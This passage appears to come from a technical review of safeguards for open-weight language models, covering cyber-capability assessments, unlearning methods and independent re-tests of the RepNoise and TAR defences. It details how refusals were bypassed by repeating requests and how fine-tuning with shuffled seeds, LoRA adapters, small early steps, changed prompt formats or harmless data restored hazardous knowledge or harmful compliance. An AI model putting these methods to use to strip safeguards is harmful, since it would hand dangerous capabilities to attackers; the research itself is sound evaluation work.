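OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of August 2025. Attackers now have better ones, so the release of gpt-oss probably adds even less risk now than it did then. But if each developer only has to show that its model is just slightly better than the last one, a series of small steps can still lead to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend judging absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

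In internal tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best hosted models in cybersecurity. By mid-2026, the gap for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI did not specially optimise either model to maximise its performance, and it met few refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

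Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was stronger than both Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's announced deadline for releasing the weights. The assessment covers only cybersecurity and reports no fine-tuning to remove refusals or increase ability.

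| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score for exploiting known flaws in a browser component | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench: tasks in which the model gained full control over what code runs | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and included a deliberate path for the attacker, so this falls well short of breaking into a well-protected company. It is still a clear change from 2025, when neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, though those networks were different. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

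Someone who wants to use Kimi K3 for hacking may therefore not need to remove its refusals. The assessment does not show how much better Kimi K3 would become at hacking after the kind of training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The small gain for gpt-oss is weak evidence on this, because its main problem was poor general skill at long tasks, and Kimi K3 is evidently better at those. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public, but in the same way as other open-weight models, without special optimisation.

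Elsewhere, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined whether fine-tuning undoes data filtering in protein models, which are smaller and more specialised than general language models.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber capabilities before the planned release of its weights. Unlike refusal training, this is meant to weaken the skill itself, so a durability test would have to try to restore that skill by fine-tuning. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Even if the reduction lasts, an attacker could avoid it by starting from the Kimi K3 weights, to which Moonshot had not applied it.

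## Relearning after unlearning in language models

After OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, the model could answer with whatever biology it had learned. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, so that a model that complies with a request still answers incorrectly. Researchers usually test unlearning by fine-tuning the model and checking whether the correct answers return. This test is ambiguous because fine-tuning can also teach the model those answers from scratch.

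### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses:

L_forget + αL_retain

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, L_retain is low when it still does well on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing L_forget = log P(y | x), the log-probability of a text y given the context x. Pure gradient ascent has no retain loss; the version with one is called gradient difference. As Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Unlearning*, the forget loss has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the text's probability long after the model has stopped producing it, which can ruin the model. When Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied pure gradient ascent to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in *Unlearning That Lasts*,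 its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 23.4%, which is no better than guessing.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Its forget loss is

(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β), with ρ = P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)

where P₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), a factor that equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, the factor is down to 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less likely than before. That sounds extreme, but a 20-token answer gets there if each token becomes about three times less likely.

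RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes a model's internal activations. If h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and h₀(x) its value in the original model, the two losses are

L_forget = ‖h(x) − cu‖² and L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The first applies to forget-set texts and the second to retain-set texts. The vector u is a random direction, fixed in advance, and c sets its length. The layer learns to output the same meaningless vector for every forget-set text. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to flooding the network with noise that obscures the knowledge, which suggests that the knowledge may still be there.

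### WMDP and TOFU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Guessing yields about 25%. Dang and colleagues tested a close variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activation, using the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, and MMLU accuracy only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

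During pre-training, a model learns the knowledge that WMDP tests, so training a comparison model without that knowledge would be very expensive. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors. Testers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about these authors, then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of that data. To make the comparison model, they fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the remaining data.

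TOFU also has weaknesses. Singh and colleagues point out that many of its questions need only a yes or a no, so a model that has forgotten everything still gets half of them right. Models also learn TOFU's facts in a short round of fine-tuning, which may make those facts easier to remove permanently than facts learned in pre-training.

### Old knowledge or new learning?

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 100 successive requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Unlearning by gradient ascent cut the model's accuracy on those texts from 78.9% to 9.1%. Fine-tuning on the same texts brought it back to 80.0%.

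The model's internal activations also moved back toward their original state. For each layer, Xu and colleagues found the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary, and measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. Averaged over the layers, the distance was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after relearning. They conclude that the unlearning had suppressed the information without erasing it.

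That may be right, but the accuracy figures can't establish it, because the relearning data were the test material. Another model had barely forgotten anything after unlearning with NPO and a retain loss that kept its outputs close to the original model's. It scored 77.6% before the same relearning and 83.8% after, well above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may help a model reorganise what it has learned, but a simpler explanation is that training on the test texts raises the score.

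The activations are also inconclusive. The distance fell on the retain set too, from 8.8 to 1.1, although the model was never meant to forget that data. The measure evidently reflects the network's general condition, which can recover without the model regaining a particular fact.

Fine-tuning on other data had much less effect than fine-tuning on the forgotten texts. Xu and colleagues cut accuracy on the forget set to 37.8% with a version of gradient difference that updates only the most influential weights. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it to 46.9%. In a second run, unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. The forgotten texts may work better because they restore knowledge that is still in the weights, or because they contain the answers.

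In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a way to test whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They make a model unlearn a collection of facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and test it on the others. The facts must be independent, so that the held-out ones can't be inferred from the ones used for training. For example, if a model is retrained on the dates of some battles and then gives the right dates for others, its weights must still have contained those dates after unlearning. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. They also found signs that tests overestimate durability when they use facts taught in an extra round of fine-tuning, as TOFU does.

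### Recovery from the retain set

A tester can also fine-tune on data that contains none of the forgotten facts. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did this on TOFU and included the comparison model. They measured extraction strength, the largest share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the part before it. A model that needs the first 30% of the answer scores 0.7.

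The table shows a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after unlearning 10% of the TOFU data. Each fine-tuning run made one pass through its data.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After the retain set | After the forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model (never saw the forget set) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
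| NPO | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| RMU | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The retain set contains no information about the forgotten authors, and the comparison model learned nothing about them from it. But all four unlearned models recovered a good deal of their knowledge of those authors, so that knowledge must have survived unlearning. The comparison model learned almost nothing even from a single pass over the forget set, so the 0.70 for RMU is almost entirely recovery.

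RMU's result depends heavily on the model and the data. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.03 after unlearning, 0.06 after training on the retain set and 0.08 after training on the forget set, all close to the comparison model's score. After training on both sets together, it scored 0.81. Testing the two sets only separately would have made this unlearning look durable. Training on the forget set alone is also very short, at about 50 steps, and the retain set is nine times as large.

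### JensUn

Singh and colleagues report the best evidence that unlearning can last. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the original answer. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction for the next token, P, and a distribution Q that puts all its probability on the target token:

½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

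KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The retain loss uses the same formula to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.

JensUn's advantage over plain KL comes in the first training steps. If the model gives the target token probability q, the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) for plain KL and q(1 − q) ln[(1 + q)/q] for JensUn. Before unlearning, the model is very unlikely to answer "No idea", so q is small. At q = 0.001, the gradient size is about 2.0 for plain KL and 0.007 for JensUn. Plain KL therefore changes the model abruptly at the start, when the retain loss is still zero and does nothing to limit the change. JensUn starts with small changes, and the gradients of its forget and retain losses stay similar in size as training continues.

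For the main test, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions on five historical topics, including the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars, whose answers were names, dates and places. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 paraphrases, both with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama retained 76% of the facts by this measure. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model for 600 steps, either on 200 general-knowledge questions or on 400 retain-set questions about neighbouring topics such as Apollo 11.

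| Method | After unlearning | After general knowledge | After neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Plain KL | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps of unlearning | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps of unlearning | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions restored most of what gradient difference had hidden, so a company could undo this kind of unlearning by accident. The same fine-tuning restored little in models unlearned with RMU, although they had also forgotten less to begin with. JensUn withstood fine-tuning on neighbouring topics only after the longer unlearning training of 400 steps, which gave the other methods no such benefit.

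Singh and colleagues then ran a held-out test like Deeb and Roger's. They retrained a JensUn model on the questions for two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions for the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model's knowledge was spread evenly over the topics, it would have known about 46 of the 60, so retraining recovered roughly a fifth of that knowledge. Within a single topic, the Salem witch trials, retraining on up to 10 of the 20 questions never recovered the answer to more than one of the remaining questions.

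This is much less than the 88% that Deeb and Roger recovered, but the two tests used different facts and scoring. Singh and colleagues ran the held-out test only on their own method, JensUn, so it's hard to know how much of the low figure is due to JensUn and how much to a weak attack. A thousand steps on 40 short answers may mostly teach a model to recite those answers. Testing gradient difference under the same conditions would help settle this.

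### Which weights the unlearning changed

Siddiqui and colleagues, whose image classifiers regained forgotten examples, argue that unlearning is harder to reverse the further it moves the weights from their original values. Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't show which weights have moved. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, moving its weights almost as far as their own unlearning method does. The model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

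Their alternative starts from the gradient of a single layer. The layer computes outputs zᵢ = ΣⱼWᵢⱼxⱼ from inputs xⱼ, so the gradient of a loss L for one weight is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · xⱼ

If input j is zero on all the fine-tuning data, this gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change. Suppose an input is nonzero only on text about virology. Fine-tuning on other text will then leave edits to that input's weights intact. But it will change weights that ordinary text also uses, so edits to those weights may not last.

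Chen and colleagues turn this into a score. Let fⱼ and rⱼ be the average strength of input j on the forget set and the retain set. A weight matters to the forget set in proportion to |Wᵢⱼ|fⱼ/rⱼ, and to the retain set in proportion to |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ/fⱼ. If an input is four times as strong on the forget set, for example, the first number is sixteen times the second. The score, called the forget-retain alignment gap, is

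cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where F and R contain these numbers for every weight and D contains the squared changes that unlearning made. The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the weights with the largest numbers. A high score therefore means that unlearning changed the weights that matter to the forget set and left the others alone.

The argument holds only for small steps, because earlier layers change as training goes on and may activate inputs that were silent. It is also weaker if the attacker has forget-set data, which activates those inputs directly. Nor does it carry over exactly to LoRA. The adapter's matrix A starts out random, so training B also changes the weights on silent inputs, though there is no reason to expect those changes to move the weights back towards their old values.

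Even so, the score predicted recovery fairly well when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78 (−1 would be perfect), compared with −0.36 for distance. It takes 25 seconds to compute for the 1-billion-parameter model, while their shortest relearning test takes about half an hour. The score mainly distinguishes pruning, which deletes a small share of the weights, from methods that change all the weights a little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks those other methods only coarsely.

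They also used this idea to build an unlearning method called forget-retain pruning. It sets 3% of the MLP weights to zero, choosing those that matter to the forget set but not to the retain set. The next table shows extraction strength on TOFU during longer fine-tuning on both sets. Its RMU and NPO models differ from those in the earlier table.

| Passes through the data | Comparison model | RMU | NPO | Forget-retain pruning |
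|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge eventually returns after every unlearning method, and that what matters is how fast. However, the comparison model had no such knowledge to recover and still reached 0.37 after ten passes, so a good part of every score in the bottom row may reflect new learning. The first few rows are better evidence of what survived unlearning.

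Pruning slows recovery but considerably reduces the model's general capability. On TOFU, it lowered general usefulness to about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the comparison model. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it cut MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8% and still left cybersecurity accuracy at 42.9%, far above guessing. Fine-tuning on the retain set did not raise cybersecurity accuracy, but the pruned model already answered too many questions correctly to have forgotten the subject.

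### Damage, repair and collapse

Unlearning often damages more than its target, and fine-tuning can repair that damage. If a test reports only the forget-set score, this repair may look like the return of hazardous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports results for the target, related knowledge that the model should keep, and general knowledge, which makes it possible to check for this mistake.

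One experiment applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using material from WMDP, then trained an adapter on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, or only about 65 steps. Each cell below gives accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning.

| Method | WMDP biology | Related computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | 75% | 65.7% |
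| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 50% → 75% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 30% → 75% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 55% → 75% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 40% → 40% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, cut accuracy on ordinary computer-security questions from 75% to 30%, although this knowledge was not a target of unlearning. Relearning restored all of the lost accuracy. Some of the rise on WMDP could come from recovering this ordinary knowledge, since questions about hazardous techniques may also require it. The security scores differ by multiples of five points, so the test probably had only 20 questions. A larger set of 100 questions confirms the damage, with 32% correct after adaptive RMU, but there are no results for that set after relearning.

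Repair is unlikely to explain the whole rise. RMU left general knowledge almost intact, so the model could still handle multiple-choice questions. Fifty documents are also unlikely to contain the answers to most of the 1,273 biology questions. If the model were learning the answers anew, there would be no particular reason for its score to end up within about a point of the original, as it did for all three of these methods.

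Ataee and Triantafillou draw attention to the opposite mistake. Gradient ascent gained nothing from relearning, which looks like perfect durability until one sees that the model was guessing at everything. Their framework, TRIAGE, detects such cases from inside the network. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It then compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning:

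‖F(θ) − F(θ′)‖ / ‖F(θ)‖

F is the list of sensitivities, θ the original weights and θ′ the unlearned weights. On general text, the change was 0.2% for RMU and 15.3% for gradient ascent. A large change on general text indicates a broken model. An ordinary general-knowledge test would have been enough to show this for gradient ascent, since its score of 26.8% is barely above chance.

A model will show no recovery from relearning if the unlearning never worked. On the larger Qwen3-32B, accuracy on WMDP biology was 83.0% after RMU, slightly above the original 81.5%, and relearning barely changed it. If models were compared only by their gain from relearning, this one would appear to be among the most durable.

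Collapse isn't always permanent. In Zephyr, gradient ascent also reduced WMDP accuracy to chance, but the same 50 documents raised it by 16.5 points. On TOFU, gradient ascent reduced the usefulness of Chen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model to zero. One pass through the retain set restored it to 0.60, about the same as the comparison model, and also restored much of what the model had known about the forgotten authors.

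## TAR and RepNoise under independent re-testing

RepNoise and TAR, two defences for language models from 2024, are meant to keep a model's safeguards working after someone fine-tunes it, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are meant to control only how the model behaves at release. The developers of RepNoise and TAR reported that the safeguards survived training on thousands of examples or for thousands of steps. When other researchers repeated some of the tests, changing the order of the training examples was often enough to break both defences.

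### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the view that safety training leaves harmful abilities in the network and only routes around them, much as the wrapper hypothesis holds. RepNoise therefore changes the model's internal activations on harmful text as well as its answers. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

L_harmless + αL_noise − βL_harmful

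L_harmless and L_harmful are the ordinary next-token losses on harmless and harmful text, and α and β are weights. These two terms together amount to gradient difference. The new part is the noise term,

L_noise = KL(p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

where z is a layer's activation on a harmful text x, and N(0, I) is standard random noise. If the activations looked like the same noise whatever the text, they would carry no information about it, and later layers would have nothing to build a harmful answer from.

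In practice, Rosati and colleagues estimate this term by comparing samples of activations with samples of noise. A set of activations can resemble noise as a whole even if each activation can still be matched to the text that produced it, so a low noise loss does not prove that the information has been removed.

RepNoise has to change the early layers to work. Freezing the first ten layers while applying it made the defence fail completely, whereas freezing the last twelve made little difference.

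In the main test, Llama-2-7b-Chat was treated with RepNoise and then fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates. A classifier scored the model's answers to test questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Defence | Before the attack | After the weakest attack | After the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
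| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise's average classifier score never rose above 0.13 in the six attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) say this means the model still refused over 90% of the test questions after training on up to 10,000 examples, although an average classifier score is not quite a refusal rate. The defence seemed to have almost no effect on the model's other abilities. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did.

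Rosati and colleagues themselves reported that a more thorough search of training settings or harmful questions from a different collection could still defeat RepNoise.

### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and applied it mainly to hazardous knowledge. Their 2025 revision, published under the same title, describes the method more fully and adds new results.

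The first stage, Random Mapping, scrambles the model's activations on the forget set. It gives each token a fixed random vector r and trains the activation h at every layer to line up with it, by minimising

1 − |cos(h, r)|

plus the ordinary loss on the retain set. RMU, by contrast, pushes all forget-set text towards one random vector at one layer. Random Mapping alone cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then brought it back to 61.6% on average, so this stage hides knowledge without protecting the hiding place.

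The second stage is tamper-resistance training. It minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is an average over several kinds of attack. L_TR measures how far the attack has succeeded, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and normal ability.

Each round of this stage has an inner loop, in which a program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps. At intervals, it measures L_TR on hazardous text that the attack has not used. It then restores the weights from before the attack and changes them so that the same attack would achieve less. The biology version of TAR went through 750 rounds.

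Like ResAlign, the defence for image models, TAR avoids calculating the exact gradient through the simulated attack. It writes attack(θ) as θ + δ and treats δ, the attacker's change, as fixed, so the gradient measured at the attacked weights applies directly to θ. ResAlign starts with the same approximation but then corrects it.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. An obvious option is to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained in this way sends the loss sharply upwards for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovers. They therefore maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions instead,

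−Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. With the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, the maximum is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. An attacker who ends up near this value has a model that cannot predict text at all.

The retain term protects the model's other abilities:

L_retain = L_LM(x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

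L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on a harmless text x, and h₀ is the model's activation at the start of the second stage. The squared difference keeps activations on harmless text close to h₀.

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported testing TAR against up to 28 fine-tuning attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. Accuracy on the biology questions was 24.0% before the attacks and averaged 31.3% after them. With RMU, it rose from 31.2% to 57.7%. They concluded that adversaries could not remove TAR's safeguard even after thousands of steps. However, TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous topic from 67.3% to 54.9%.

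### Five random seeds

Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 study in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid much of Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusal training. For the re-test, Qi and colleagues used the TAR and RepNoise models that the developers had released and checked their own re-implementations with both teams. They first repeated the published attacks with the original code and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples.

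Qi and colleagues reproduced RepNoise's published results when they kept the examples in a fixed order, as its original code did. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high on harmfulness as the undefended model.

TAR also proved less durable in re-testing than first reported. Qi and colleagues re-ran three of its published 1,000-step attacks on biology knowledge, five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, accuracy exceeded 60% in the best run of every attack, up from about 25% before fine-tuning. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they were real results, but they didn't show the most damage these attacks could do.

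Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a software library had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default one, which explained why their tests had shown so little variation. As a result, the tests had used only example orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they fixed this, the defence held for about 500 steps across seeds, and results at 1,000 steps varied widely.

This variation matters because an attacker can keep the best run and discard the rest. A defence that stops four out of five independent runs would look strong in a single test, but an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of breaking it at least once. Repeating the attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that a full fine-tuning run on TAR's forget set took up to 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. One H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed would need about 40 minutes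 for that.

Replacing each team's own training program with a widely used standard one made the attacks stronger and more consistent. With the standard program, the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one. RepNoise's original program had trained the attacker's model partly on padding, the filler tokens that make examples equally long.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in the original RepNoise test appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. This overlap is a flaw in the test, but it does not explain why RepNoise failed. When they built new sets with no overlap, the defended and undefended models were again about equally harmful after fine-tuning.

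### The average hid the LoRA runs

TAR's own paper had already reported that the two LoRA attacks among its 28 attacks on biology knowledge largely broke the safeguard. But its main table gives the average over all 28, which two results barely change. For example, if two attacks restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 28%, which looks like almost complete protection.

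Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset and differed only in settings such as the optimiser or the number of examples per step. Adding more variants of an attack that fails would lower the average further without making the model safer.

The 2025 version of the paper reports results for each of 26 attacks of 500 steps. Eighteen left biology accuracy at 30% or below. The other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%, with the two LoRA attacks reaching 68% and 62%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, so the stronger LoRA attack recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, while the average over all 26 attacks was only 35.2%. Each of these figures is an average over three seeds, so the best single runs may have recovered more.

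TAR's training probably explains the gap, because all six attacks it simulated for biology updated every weight in the model and none used an adapter. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the failures to this kind of mismatch between simulated and real attacks. Omitting adapter attacks is a serious problem for an open-weight model, because someone with little hardware is most likely to use LoRA.

### Prompt formats and side effects

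Qi and colleagues recovered some of the hidden biology knowledge from the first TAR model without fine-tuning, by changing the format of the test questions. The standard WMDP test presents a question as plain text and compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The researchers added a beginning-of-text marker, wrapped the question in Llama 3's usual chat format, or did both. The table shows biology accuracy in each format, including for a second TAR model that the developers released later.

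| Prompt format | Undefended model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format with opening marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

In the chat format, models often write a sentence before choosing a letter, so the letter probabilities are a poor measure of accuracy. When people or GPT-4o graded the full answers, the first TAR model scored above 45%. Testing only the plain format would have made the model appear to have lost its knowledge of the subject.

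Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to contaminated data. Their retain set contained a lot of material that the model was supposed to forget, so the training both suppressed and preserved the same knowledge. They cleaned the data and trained the second model, which scored close to random guessing in every format. The five-seed tests described above used this corrected model.

But the second model also lost much of its knowledge of harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often replied with strings of unrelated word fragments. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. The answers had an average perplexity of 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

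Other abilities suffered too:

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Answers rated most harmful, out of 330 harmful requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR's developers measured general knowledge with MMLU, which shows a moderate loss. MMLU only requires choosing a letter, while the mathematics and programming tests require a coherent answer of some length, which the TAR models often could not write. The last row shows that protecting one kind of knowledge weakened the model's ordinary refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have partly forgotten its refusal training during the extra training for TAR.

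### Where TAR's resistance came from

Qi and colleagues also tested both defences for incidental recovery, to see whether the suppressed material was still in the weights.

For RepNoise, they fine-tuned the model on 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers, using either ordinary instructions from Alpaca or examples that taught the model to adopt an obedient persona. Both sets largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions, with less than half the computation of the attack with 10,000 harmful examples. Rosati and colleagues had found that RepNoise could withstand similar attacks, so the outcome evidently depends on the details. But they had also found that harmless training could weaken the defense. After such training on one of their five text-generation tasks, the weakest harmful attack raised the RepNoise model's score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without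 that training.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on the retain set alone, and it regained much of its accuracy on the biology questions. The retain texts came from a collection filtered for relevance to biology, minus those that a language model had labelled as cell biology, so a few may have touched on related subjects and contributed to the recovery. But some runs also restored accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity, which the model had lost even though TAR targeted only biology. Biology texts could not have taught it cybersecurity, so that knowledge must have survived, and fine-tuning partly repaired general damage.

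Many attacks on TAR had failed, and Qi and colleagues looked for the reason in the attacker's training loss. It spiked in the first few steps, where the gradients were enormous. They suspect that these gradients cause huge, unintended changes to the weights, which wreck the model before it can relearn anything. To check this, they designed an attack that kept the early steps small. The spike mostly disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the model regained most of its biology accuracy in every run. This suggests that TAR disrupts the start of training but doesn't remove the knowledge.

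TAR maximises entropy to avoid a failure close to this one, and Tamirisa and colleagues' own measurements show that it partly succeeded, since the disruption lasted well beyond the opening steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that the training objective works as intended. But one would also expect this result if the first few steps had wrecked the model, because a model that gives every token about the same probability has lost its ability to predict language in general, not only text about biology.

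Two other results from Tamirisa and colleagues support this reading. Wherever TAR kept biology accuracy low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was low too. When they left out Random Mapping and used only the second stage, the model scored 47.3% on biology before the attacks and 35.5% on average after them. Most of those attacks trained the model on biology, which would not normally make it worse at the subject.

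Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. A wrecked model is no help to an attacker, but the attacker still has the original file and can try again with different settings. Knowledge missing from the model would be a more lasting obstacle, because the attacker would have to find and supply it. The damage can also affect innocent users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a model could perform poorly after harmless fine-tuning if the data happened to include material from the forget set.

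### Further tests at MIT and in TamperBench

Zhang (2025) also found variation between runs in an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested TAR against both full fine-tuning and adapters. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. Zhang considers this a critical risk because one successful run is enough to produce a model that anyone can misuse.

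TAR was also the defended model in TamperBench that had lost much of its general ability before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues measured harmful answers rather than hazardous knowledge, and found that TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But before the attacks, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Incorrectly formatted answers accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

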